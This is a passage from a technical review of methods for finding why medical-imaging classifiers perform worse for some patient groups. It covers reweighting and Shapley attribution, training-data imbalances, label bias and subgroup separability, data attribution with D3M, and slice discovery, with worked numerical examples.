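To check a candidate V, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that V has the same distribution as in the subgroup, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the subgroup. In the device example, reweighting all diseased patients so that 30% have a device gives a sensitivity of 69%, the same as for women, so the device explains the gap.

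Medical images complicate this method. Petersen and colleagues note that a patient's sex is clearly identifiable from a chest X-ray, so label shift can't hold exactly for men and women. Controlling for the entire image doesn't help much either. If the group can almost always be identified from the image, giving weight to images that resemble women's puts nearly all the weight on women's own images. Women are then compared with themselves, and the difference will be close to zero however badly the model performs on them. Controlling for a named feature, such as the device, age or X-ray view, is more informative.

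An explained gap may still be fixable. Pfohl and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, a very poor model that doesn't use group membership passes the test that controls for X, just as the optimal model does. The test doesn't distinguish between ambiguous images that are hard for every model and those that are hard only for this one. Their experiments used simulated data and US census records rather than images, so they support the theory but don't show how well the method works for vision models.

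### Changing the training data and then the test data

Glocker and colleagues examined whether gaps between racial groups came from what the network had learned. They trained one network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then tested each on both datasets. A gap caused by something peculiar to one training set should change when the network is trained on the other.

They also resampled each test set so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease frequencies. "No finding" in the table means the network labels the scan free of disease, so a false positive is a sick patient it labels healthy. Each cell gives the rate for White patients, then for Black patients.

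| Test set and rate | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Same training, resampled test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, false positives for "no finding" | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, false positives for "no finding" | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.21 |
| CheXpert, sensitivity for effusion | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.72 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity for effusion | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.80 |

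Swapping the training data left the gaps largely unchanged, so Glocker and colleagues suggest that the composition of the test sets may be responsible. The resampling supports this for "no finding", where the gap in false positives disappears on CheXpert and nearly disappears on MIMIC-CXR. Age is a plausible reason, because Black patients in these datasets are younger on average and the networks' outputs for younger patients lean towards "no finding". But the resampling changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to age.

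The swap is weaker evidence on its own, because two training sets can share a fault. In both, over three-quarters of the scans are of White patients, and effusion is less common among Black patients. A network could learn from either dataset to expect less effusion in Black patients. The gap in sensitivity to effusion remained after both the swap and the resampling, so this learned expectation could still explain it, as could label errors or features that the resampling did not balance.

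Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are in fact worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but the evidence is mixed. After resampling, the gap on MIMIC-CXR still looks like a threshold effect, with a Youden's J of 0.64 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients. On CheXpert, J was 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for White patients, and the AUC was also slightly lower for Black patients. Resampling also shrank the interval around Black patients' sensitivity from about 3 points on either side to about 1. Sampling with replacement repeats scans without adding new patients, so the narrower interval probably overstates the certainty.

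### Dividing a gap among several causes

Resampling works best when the investigator suspects one or two features. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces a four-step method for dividing a performance difference among many possible causes. The method compares a source dataset with a target dataset, such as data from two hospitals, but the arithmetic is the same with men as the source and women as the target.

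1. **List the mechanisms.** The investigator draws a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. A variable's *mechanism* is its distribution given its direct causes, and the product of all the mechanisms is the distribution of the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) illustrates why this is useful. If users' activity changes only because more of them are young, the mechanism linking demographics to activity has stayed the same, and the cause is the change in demographics.

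2. **Define the mixtures.** For every subset S of the mechanisms, imagine data in which the mechanisms in S are as in the target and the rest are as in the source. The value v(S) is the model's performance on that mixture minus its performance on the source.

3. **Estimate performance by importance weighting.** Since nobody has data from these mixtures, the method reweights the source data. The weight of each example is the product, over the mechanisms in S, of its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Zhang and colleagues estimate these ratios with classifiers trained to tell source from target data. In the device example, a diseased man with a device would get a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and one without a device 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The weighted sensitivity is 69%, as for women.

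4. **Share out the difference.** The effect of changing a mechanism can depend on what has already changed, so the method averages over all possible orders. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i.

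The order matters for the 13-point gap described earlier. Changing how common devices are lowers sensitivity by 6 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 7 points. The other mechanism is how images look in diseased patients with and without a device. The network is the same for everyone, so if it detects disease less often in women without a device than in men without one, and the labels are right, the women's images must differ from the men's. Changing how the images look lowers sensitivity by 5 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its share is 6. With two mechanisms, Shapley values give the same split as the averages used earlier.

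Zhang and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits by changing the link between colour and label. The method correctly attributed the whole drop in a standard network's accuracy to this change. For a network trained with group DRO, which had learned not to rely on colour, it attributed almost nothing to the change. They also tested it on microscope images from five hospitals, where the task was to find tumour tissue. There, it attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to the images rather than to the relation between images and labels.

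Zhang and colleagues' most useful test for root-cause analysis used hospital records instead of images. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care did worse in the southern United States than in the Midwest, and their method attributed 29.5% of the difference to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the difference by 36.6%. This supports the attribution, though they had deliberately removed many older patients from the original training data. The two percentages need not match, because the attribution is a Shapley value, which describes a fixed model, and retraining produces a new model.

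### When the attribution can go wrong

Jones and Glocker pointed out that the results depend on the causal graph, which the data alone can't determine. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the same loss of performance should be attributed to X if X causes Y, and to Y if Y causes X. Medical images raise this problem because a disease affects how an X-ray looks, but a label written by someone who read the X-ray is an effect of the image.

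A wrong graph can hide the actual cause. In the experiment with coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues also tried treating each variable separately, ignoring its causes. The method then never identified colour as a cause, because the overall share of each colour had stayed the same and only its link to the label had changed.

Importance weighting also requires *overlapping* data, meaning that everything in the target must also occur in the source. If no man in the data has a certain kind of device, reweighting the men cannot show how the model handles it. Weighting whole images makes this problem worse, because a classifier that can recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly produces weights close to zero or extremely large. In an experiment with generated faces, Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the image out of the list of mechanisms, partly because it was too high-dimensional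 to work with easily.

Even with overlap, the estimates can be poor. In a simulation with only two variables, the larger contribution was known to be 0.169, and the typical error was about 0.17 with 5,000 samples and about 0.04 with 50,000. Many subgroups in medical datasets are smaller than that, and their images are far more complicated than the simulated data.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They used scans of 53 patients from four centres, with lesions outlined by seven annotators. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, the method attributed 7.4% (± 8.9%) of lost overlap with the reference outline to annotation and 1.6% (± 7.1%) to image acquisition. When they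 tested on a new centre instead, it attributed 6.5% (± 9.1%) to acquisition and 2.6% (± 5.8%) to annotation.

In both experiments, the factor that Gordaliza and colleagues had set out to change made the larger contribution. The first experiment also shows a measurement problem, since a network can seem to get worse simply because a different person drew the reference outlines. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so the method would be unreliable for any single comparison. Gordaliza and colleagues say the method still needs testing on synthetic data with known answers.

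*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, instead of a causal graph. It attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes in how many cases go each way at each question, and reports how much of the change remains unexplained. For a neural network, it fits a separate tree to approximate the network.

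This method could help explain why a model flags disease more often in one group, provided the images have annotations for the tree to use. It would not explain a gap in accuracy, because it considers only the predictions, not whether they are correct. A nearly complete explanation is also not necessarily causal. In an example with 100 trees trained to predict breast cancer, the unexplained share of the change in predictions ranged from 31.2% to 0.4%, and the method chose the tree with the lowest share. That tree could still split on features that are only correlated with the cause.

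## Which causes can produce the same gap, and how are they told apart?

If a gap remains after the investigator has checked the metric, the sample and the test labels, its cause lies in the training data, the images or the network. Different faults can lower a group's accuracy by the same amount, but the investigator can tell them apart by how the gap responds to changes such as adding images or correcting labels.

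### Four faults in the make-up of the training data

Yang and colleagues treat an image x as a combination of core features, which determine its label y, and attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the label as

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be the same in training and in use. The other two, the *attribute term* and the *class term*, depend on which images are in the training set. The denominators cancel when the odds of two labels are compared. For a waterbird on land in the Waterbirds training set, the attribute term divides the odds of "waterbird" by 19, and the class term divides them by a further 3.3, because 77% of the images show landbirds. The evidence from the bird itself would have to favour "waterbird" by more than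 about 63 to 1 to outweigh both.

The framework gives four basic types of fault. One is the spurious correlation defined earlier, and the others are:

- **Attribute imbalance:** some value of an attribute is rare in training, whatever the label.
- **Class imbalance:** one label is much rarer than another in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test images have an attribute that no training image has.

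An investigator can measure spurious correlations, label imbalance and attribute imbalance before training a model. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation with the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, 2I(A; Y) / [H(A) + H(Y)], where I is mutual information and H is entropy. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the Waterbirds training set it is about 0.67. They measure imbalance by dividing entropy by its maximum, which gives 1 if all values are equally common. In Waterbirds this is about 0.78 for the bird types and 0.83 for the backgrounds.

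The decomposition explains attribute imbalance less well than the other types. If an attribute is equally rare under every label, the attribute term leaves the odds unchanged. The harm must then come from having too few examples to learn what the label looks like in images with that attribute, and the formula does not describe that.

Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network each fault affects. They split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier and trained one or the other on rebalanced data. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, averaged over the datasets where each fault is dominant.

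| Dominant fault | Rebalancing the feature extractor | Rebalancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With a spurious correlation or class imbalance, standard training apparently produces adequate features but combines them badly. With a rare attribute, the features themselves need to improve, though the gain of 1.1 is small. Neither kind of rebalancing helps with an attribute missing from the training data, because there are no examples of it to rebalance. Many of the 12 datasets have more than one fault, so these averages are only a rough guide to any single dataset.

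### Labels, images and model size

The four types assume that the labels are right, that the images are equally informative and that the network is large enough. Each assumption can fail for one group.

*Label bias* means that the systematic labelling errors discussed earlier are concentrated in one group. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

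The task may also be harder for one group because its images carry less information. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) gives the example of breast tissue, which can cast a shadow over the lungs on a chest X-ray. The task can also be easier for one group. Patients with poor access to care may have more advanced disease when they are scanned, and because advanced disease is easier to detect, it can hide a model's weakness in their group.

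Poor image quality can create a gap even when it is equally poor for every group. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows this for linear regression. Random noise in the input flattens the fitted line, so predictions are worst for a group whose typical values are far from the population average.

A network that is too small may be unable to learn one rule for the majority and another for a smaller group. Compression, which removes weights or stores them less precisely, could create the same limit after training. Developers can check for both causes with little effort. If the network gets many of the subgroup's *training* images wrong, it may be too small or too strongly regularised. If it gets them right but fails on new ones, size is an unlikely cause. To check compression, the developer can run the original and compressed networks on the same images and see whether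 the gap is larger in the compressed one.

The next table shows what to expect if each cause acts alone. "More subgroup data" means images collected and labelled the same way as the existing ones.

| Cause | More subgroup data | Balance the suspected feature | Correct the training labels | Train on the subgroup alone | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Little change | Gap shrinks | No change | Little change if the correlation holds within the subgroup | Break the correlation by reweighting, editing or collecting images |
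| Rare attribute | Gap shrinks | Small gain, since reweighting adds no new images | No change | Usually worse | Collect more varied images of the group |
| Rare class | Little change if the label mix stays the same | Little change unless the classes are balanced too | No change | Depends on the subgroup's label mix | Balance the classes or move the threshold |
| Attribute missing from training | Large gain from the first images | Impossible | No change | Impossible | Collect such images, or do not use the model on them |
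| Biased labels | Little change | No change | Gap shrinks | No better, perhaps worse | Relabel |
| Less informative images | Little change | No change | No change | Little change | Better images or additional measurements |
| Network too small or compressed | Little change | Errors may move to other groups | No change | Gap shrinks | A larger or less compressed network |

More data should help with only two of the seven causes. If adding data doesn't improve performance on the subgroup, that rules out a simple shortage but doesn't identify the cause. An improvement can be misleading, because adding images of a rare combination, such as waterbirds on land, also weakens the correlation between bird type and background. The earlier subsampling test is one way to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a weaker correlation.

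Training only on the subgroup raises its share of the data but also shrinks the training set, which can hide the benefit of the larger share. A gap that persists can still help narrow down the cause. Ferrante and Echeveste cite chest X-ray results in which a network was still worse at detecting a collapsed lung in women even when it had trained only on women. Too small a share of women in the training set therefore cannot fully explain the gap, but biased labels or less informative images could.

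### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a more general way to sort these causes. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of data, and taking a majority vote on every test image. The three parts of a group's expected error described earlier then have exact definitions:

- **Noise (N)** is the irreducible error of the best possible prediction.
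- **Bias (B)** comes from the majority vote differing from the best possible prediction.
- **Variance (V)** comes from individual models differing from the majority vote.

For two groups, the gap is

|(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

For classification errors, variance on an image counts as negative if the majority vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with the vote is then right. The noise term has a similar correction.

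"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, not unfairness. A difference in bias suggests that the model is not flexible enough to fit both groups. A difference in variance often comes from unequal sample sizes, and more images of the group the model does worse on may reduce it. If the noise differs, the developer has to measure something new about the cases. Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. A network trained on such labels would make the same mistakes in every training run, so those mistakes would count mainly as bias if the test labels were correct.

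Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible classifier is usually unavailable. But noise does not depend on the model, so Chen and colleagues can estimate the difference in bias between two models without knowing the noise.

The experiments used census records and text rather than images. A random forest trained on the census records predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and it made more errors for men. By one estimate, the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that noise accounts for much of the difference.

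Chen and colleagues then looked for the groups with the largest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detailed job categories could help. An investigator could do the same with images by finding where the gap is largest and asking what additional view or measurement would separate those cases.

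Group size alone was a poor guide to accuracy in predicting intensive care deaths from clinical notes. The error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 70.8%.

### Learning curves

A *learning curve* plots error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues model the error of group g as

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, at a rate set by β. The constant δ is the noise plus whatever bias would remain with unlimited data.

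Suppose a comparison group has a fixed error of 8%. Two other groups each have an error of 24% when the model trains on 400 images from each, a gap of 16 points. One is merely rare, and its error follows 3.2n^(−0.5) + 0.08, where n is the number of training images from that group. The other has less informative images, and its error follows 0.4n^(−0.5) + 0.22.

| Images of the group in training | Gap for the rare group | Gap for the group with less informative images |
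|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 points | 16 points |
| 1,600 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 6,400 | 4 points | 14.5 points |
| 25,600 | 2 points | 14.3 points |

Each fourfold increase in data halves the first gap and barely affects the second. The investigator can plot the start of the curve of gap against data size without collecting more images, by retraining on a quarter of the existing ones and then on half. Each size needs several runs because results from small samples vary by chance. The test set must also be large enough to detect the change. With 400 test images of the group, an error of 24% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall of 8 points would be clear but a fall of 1 point would not.

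Extrapolating further is risky. Chen and colleagues warn that δ is hard to estimate because the shrinking term usually dominates at practical sample sizes. In the census experiment, the gap in missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. According to their fitted curves, gaps of about 4 points in missed high earners and 8 points in false alarms would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

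A curve can flatten because the images are less informative, but also because new images have the same spurious correlation or the same labelling mistakes as the old ones. The investigator could test for a spurious correlation by balancing the suspected feature, and for labelling mistakes by correcting a sample of labels.

### Why wrong labels harm some groups more than others

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023; also reported in Jones and Glocker's primer) tested label bias on eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, such as skin photographs by age and chest X-rays by sex. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on unaltered labels.

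The damage from mislabelling one group depended on *subgroup separability*, meaning how easily a network can recognise the group from the image. Separability was measured as the AUC of a classifier trained to predict the group, and it ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, no group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability increased, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

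The explanation comes from the law of total probability. For an image x, label y and group a,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

If the network can recognise the group, P(a | x) is close to 1 for the right group, and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it has to use an average of the groups' rules.

With a threshold of 0.50, a network should predict "disease" for a scan whose true probability of disease is 0.60. If a quarter of one group's diseased patients are mislabelled as healthy, the proportion of "disease" labels on such scans in that group falls to 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. A network that can identify the group learns this proportion and predicts "healthy". If the groups are equally large and the network can't distinguish them, the other group's correct labels partly offset the errors, so the network learns the average of 0.45 and 0.60, which is 0.525, and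 still predicts "disease".

With this protection, patients in both groups get lower scores. In the example, a scan with a true probability of 0.55 would score 0.48 and count as healthy whichever group it came from. A comparison between groups would then show no gap, even though the labels had harmed both groups. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence against label bias if the groups are hard to tell apart.

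All six combinations above the 0.9 level were chest X-rays, and all five below it were photographs of skin or the retina. Image type or dataset size may therefore also matter, so these results do not establish 0.9 as a general threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing different groupings within a single dataset.

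Researchers trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue on about 192,000 mammograms. In one subgroup at a time, they changed the labels of 30% of the patients in the second-highest density category to "not dense". Some subgroups were defined by the maker of the scanner, which a network could identify perfectly. For comparison, others were random thirds of the images, which a network could not identify at all. The table gives sensitivity in the mislabelled subgroup, measured against the original labels.

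| Mislabelled subgroup | Share of images | All labels right | Wrong training labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

The first two rows support the explanation by Jones and colleagues. Wrong labels barely affected the random third but lowered sensitivity for Fujifilm images by 17 points. Sensitivity for the other two makers changed by at most a point.

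The Hologic result depends on how Stanley and colleagues chose the threshold. They set it so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" were false positives. When they mislabelled Hologic images only in training, the scores of dense images fell, but the threshold, chosen with correct labels, fell too and offset most of the drop. When the validation labels were also wrong, many dense images with high scores counted as false positives, so the threshold had to rise to keep the rate at 10%. The network then missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images.

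Correcting the validation labels is a sensible early step, since the validation set is usually much smaller than the training set. Without retraining, this would recover most of the lost sensitivity in the Hologic case, but only about two points in the Fujifilm case, because a single threshold mainly reflects the scores of the larger groups.

An investigator without clean labels can still look for suspicious ones. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, do this for networks that outline objects in images. They split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a network trained on the others, so that no network is checked against labels it was trained on. They flag a pixel if its label differs from a confident prediction, then compare the rate of flagged pixels between groups. They also record the direction of each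 mismatch, which can show that annotators draw outlines too large for one group.

The flagged pixels are only suspected label errors. Parikh and colleagues note that the flags may instead reflect systematic errors by the network, and that a low training loss in one group may mean an easier task rather than better labels. For one set of skin images with a single outline per image, they say they cannot single out label error as the cause of the observed differences. The expert relabelling described earlier would be a stronger test.

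### Tracing the gap to training examples

*Data attribution* estimates how a model's output would change if the developer left out particular training examples. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find examples that lower worst-group accuracy. The method needs group labels only for a small validation set.

1. **Estimate the effect of each example.** For a validation image z, each training example i gets a score τᵢ(z). The sum of the scores over a training set should approximate how strongly a network trained on that set would favour the right answer for z. Jain and colleagues estimate the scores with a method called TRAK. It uses the gradient, meaning how the network's output changes with small changes in its weights, and averages over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data.

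2. **Average within groups.** The average of τᵢ(z) over the validation images of group g gives τᵢ(g), the example's estimated effect on that group.

3. **Give the worst groups more weight.** If ℓ_g is the network's loss on group g, the example's overall score is

   Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τᵢ(g) / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

4. **Remove and retrain.** The developer removes the examples with a negative Aᵢ and trains a new network on the rest.

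Suppose two groups have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A training image with an effect of −0.02 on the worse group and +0.03 on the better one would score 0.73 × (−0.02) + 0.27 × 0.03, or about −0.007. The method would remove it, even though it helps the better group more than it harms the worse one.

In one CelebA task, a network classified faces as "young" or "old". Young women and old men were over-represented in the training data, so gender was a spurious feature. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. It worked after removing about 10,000 of the 50,000 images, whereas balancing the groups would have meant discarding 30,000. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 87.2%.

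A variant called Auto-D3M needs no group labels. It splits each class's validation images into two groups according to which training examples influence the model's predictions on them. This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% on the age task and 81.0% on Waterbirds.

To learn what the harmful examples had in common, Jain and colleagues averaged the scores over subpopulations defined by label and appearance. The five with the most negative averages were "young" faces with grey or blond hair and "old" faces with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Many of the images they inspected had the wrong label, such as platinum-blond hair marked as grey. When they removed all five subpopulations and retrained, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%.

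Removing the images is an intervention on the training data, so if the result holds across training runs, including them in this training set lowered worst-group accuracy. But the experiment does not show which property of the images caused the drop. It could be the wrong labels, or it could be the correlation between age and gender. Stubble and sideburns are much more common in men, so removing "old" faces with these features leaves fewer men labeled "old".

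Two further runs could separate these explanations. One would keep the images and correct their labels. If this gave most of the 11.7-point gain, the labels would be the better explanation. The other would remove the same number of images, chosen at random from the same combinations of age and gender. If this gave as large a gain, the correlation would be the better explanation.

### How accurate are the attribution scores?

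Researchers usually test attribution methods with the *linear datamodelling score*. They retrain a network on many random subsets of the training data and record its output for a test image each time. They then add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs. A score of 1 means the sums put the subsets in the same order as the outputs do. The test takes a lot of compute. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, used 400 retrained language models to compare four methods.

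*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that all the data attribution methods it compared on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, did better when they had fewer training examples to score. They may therefore do worse on medical datasets with hundreds of thousands of images. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that TRAK improved as it averaged over more networks, which supports the use of 100. But TRAK also gave informative scores for networks with random weights, so some of its accuracy may come from similarities between images rather than from what the network has learned.

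The measured correlation can also be too low, because two networks trained on the same subset give different outputs. If this randomness accounted for half the variance in the outputs, even a perfect method would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this.

More fundamentally, the test assumes that the effects of training examples add up, as *Daunce* (2025) explains. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data. The model succeeds if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing groups 1 and 3 does no harm, but removing groups 1 and 2 makes the model fail. Because the four groups play equivalent roles, they have equal scores, so adding up the scores predicts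 the same result for both removals. In a task with twelve groups, predicting the effect of whole subsets directly gave a correlation of 0.164 with the retraining results, compared with 0.031 for adding up the same method's individual scores. Both correlations are low, and the results come from only two training seeds.

D3M removes thousands of images at once, so its predictions could be wrong if the combined effect of removing them differs from the sum of their individual effects. It may tolerate considerable error in individual scores, because it averages them over many validation images and mostly needs their signs to be right. Retraining without the selected images then tests the selection, whether or not the individual scores were accurate.

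## What do the failing images have in common?

Most tests for telling causes apart need a suspected cause, such as the background of a photograph or a pacemaker on an X-ray. An investigator who has only a few hundred misclassified images must first find one. Looking through the images by eye is slow, and differences between medical scans are often too subtle to notice. *Slice discovery* automates part of the search by grouping similar images and looking for groups with many errors.

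### From images to slices

Many slice discovery methods follow roughly these steps:

1. **Turn each image into a vector.** A trained network converts the image into a long list of numbers, called its features. Similar images should get similar vectors.
2. **Reduce the dimensions.** A standard technique, principal component analysis, keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes clustering easier.
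3. **Cluster the vectors.** An algorithm puts nearby vectors in the same group.
4. **Rank the groups by error.** This should use images that played no part in forming the groups.
5. **Describe the worst groups.** A person looks at the images, or software finds the caption or recorded attributes that best set them apart.

The network used in the first step largely determines what the search can find. The tested model's own features reflect what it has learned to distinguish, but a network can also memorise the rare cases in its training data, as Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. If the model has memorised a few training images of older women, their vectors may be very different from those of new photographs of older women, which makes the failures harder to group. The paper instead uses CLIP, an image-text model that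 gives images and matching captions similar vectors, so the same space can also be used to describe the failures.

The drawback is that an outside network may group images by properties that the tested model ignores. Bissoto and colleagues searched chest X-rays twice, once with CLIP and once with BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text. The two searches found similar performance gaps but produced different descriptions. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the CLIP groups. BiomedCLIP also found a group of older patients but missed a link with body-mass index that CLIP had found. A slice's description therefore depends partly on the network that produced the features. Both searches did find a poorly classified group with many pacemakers, and such agreement is a good reason to examine a slice first.

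### Clustering with a mixture model

Domino, a common baseline in this field, uses a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each one. Bissoto and colleagues simplified it. Their version chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the feature vector of image i, ŷᵢ is the tested model's prediction, Sⱼ is group j, and γ sets how much the predictions influence the grouping. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an image fits group 1 twice as well as group 2 by appearance. The model calls the image diseased, as it does for 10% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. The image is then twice as likely to belong to group 1 as to group 2 if γ = 0, but three times as likely to belong to group 2 as to group 1 if γ = 1.

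The original Domino also uses the true labels, so it can group images by the kind of mistake. Bissoto and colleagues left out the labels so the method could run on unlabelled images from a hospital already using the model. They fitted the groups on 22,263 validation images and measured performance on 22,281 test images.

Accuracy varied more across the 15 discovered groups than across groups based on metadata (recorded information such as age, sex and X-ray view). Differences in how common the disease is in each group could explain most of that extra variation. Over the whole test set, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. The table shows what accuracy would be if the model had those rates in every group.

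| Groups | Share of images with the disease | Accuracy expected from that share alone | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From metadata | 10% to 24% | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Discovered | 8% to 61% | 0.65 to 0.90 | 0.61 to 0.92 |

The wide range of sensitivities across the discovered groups is also less informative than it looks, because the model's predictions helped to form the groups. If one group contained every image that a model classified as diseased and another contained the rest, sensitivity would be 100% in the first and 0% in the second, however good the model was. A5, the group with the lowest accuracy, is close to the first case, since the model classified almost every image in it as diseased (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02). A5 was the only group whose AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, differed significantly from that of the rest of the data. Repeating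 the search with γ = 0 would show which gaps remain when appearance alone defines the groups.

To describe each group, Bissoto and colleagues compared its metadata with that of all other images. They kept attributes with a statistically significant difference at least about as large as 50% inside the group versus 35% outside it. The groups were most strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, and less strongly with sex and other diseases.

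The metadata did not explain every group. Group A6, where the model detected only 22% of enlarged hearts, had no strong association with any recorded factor. The unusually high scores in A5 remained after controlling for all annotated factors. Groups A1 and A13 had similar profiles, but their accuracies differed by 6 points. A specialist could look through such groups for an unrecorded feature, though a single feature may not explain a group's results.

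A test with planted features gives better evidence that the method can find a hidden feature. Bissoto and colleagues added bright vertical lines to 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy training images, and independently did the same with a hospital tag. The search used no information about either feature but separated all four combinations of line and tag. An analysis that accounted only for the lines missed much larger gaps caused by the tag. Both features had a strong effect by design, so subtler ones could be harder to find.

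### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Jain and colleagues look for a pattern in the errors directly. For each class, they train a linear classifier to predict from an image's CLIP vector z whether the tested network will classify the image correctly. It computes

w · z + b

and predicts a mistake if the result is negative. The vector w is the direction in which images become easier, so −w is the direction of failure. If the mistakes have little in common, the linear classifier will predict them poorly on new images. Its accuracy on held-out images therefore measures how consistent the failure is. In experiments with celebrity faces, it rose with the strength of a planted spurious correlation.

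The same direction can select a caption. If r is the vector of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c is the vector of a more specific one, the specific caption's score is

w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The caption with the most negative score describes the hardest images. Subtracting r removes what the generic caption already says.

When the task was to classify faces as young or old, older women and younger men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the linear classifier flagged as likely mistakes. Jain and colleagues also tested 20 broad classes of small photographs, making one subtype of each class rare in training, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption with the most negative score named the rare subtype in 16 of the 20 classes. This was easier than a real search, because each list had only five captions and always included the right answer.

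Jain and colleagues' medical example shows how an association can suggest the wrong cause. Among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, 38% of all images and 55% of the misclassified ones were taken from front to back. The overall error rate was 12.6%, so the network was wrong on about 18% of front-to-back images and 9% of the others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on which way the image was taken. But the usual back-to-front view requires a patient who is well enough to stand, so front-to-back images probably include more very sick patients. The network could instead be reacting to other signs of illness in their lungs.

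The method finds only one direction per class. If the model fails on foxes both in dry grass and behind fences, the method may mix the two problems or find only the more common one.

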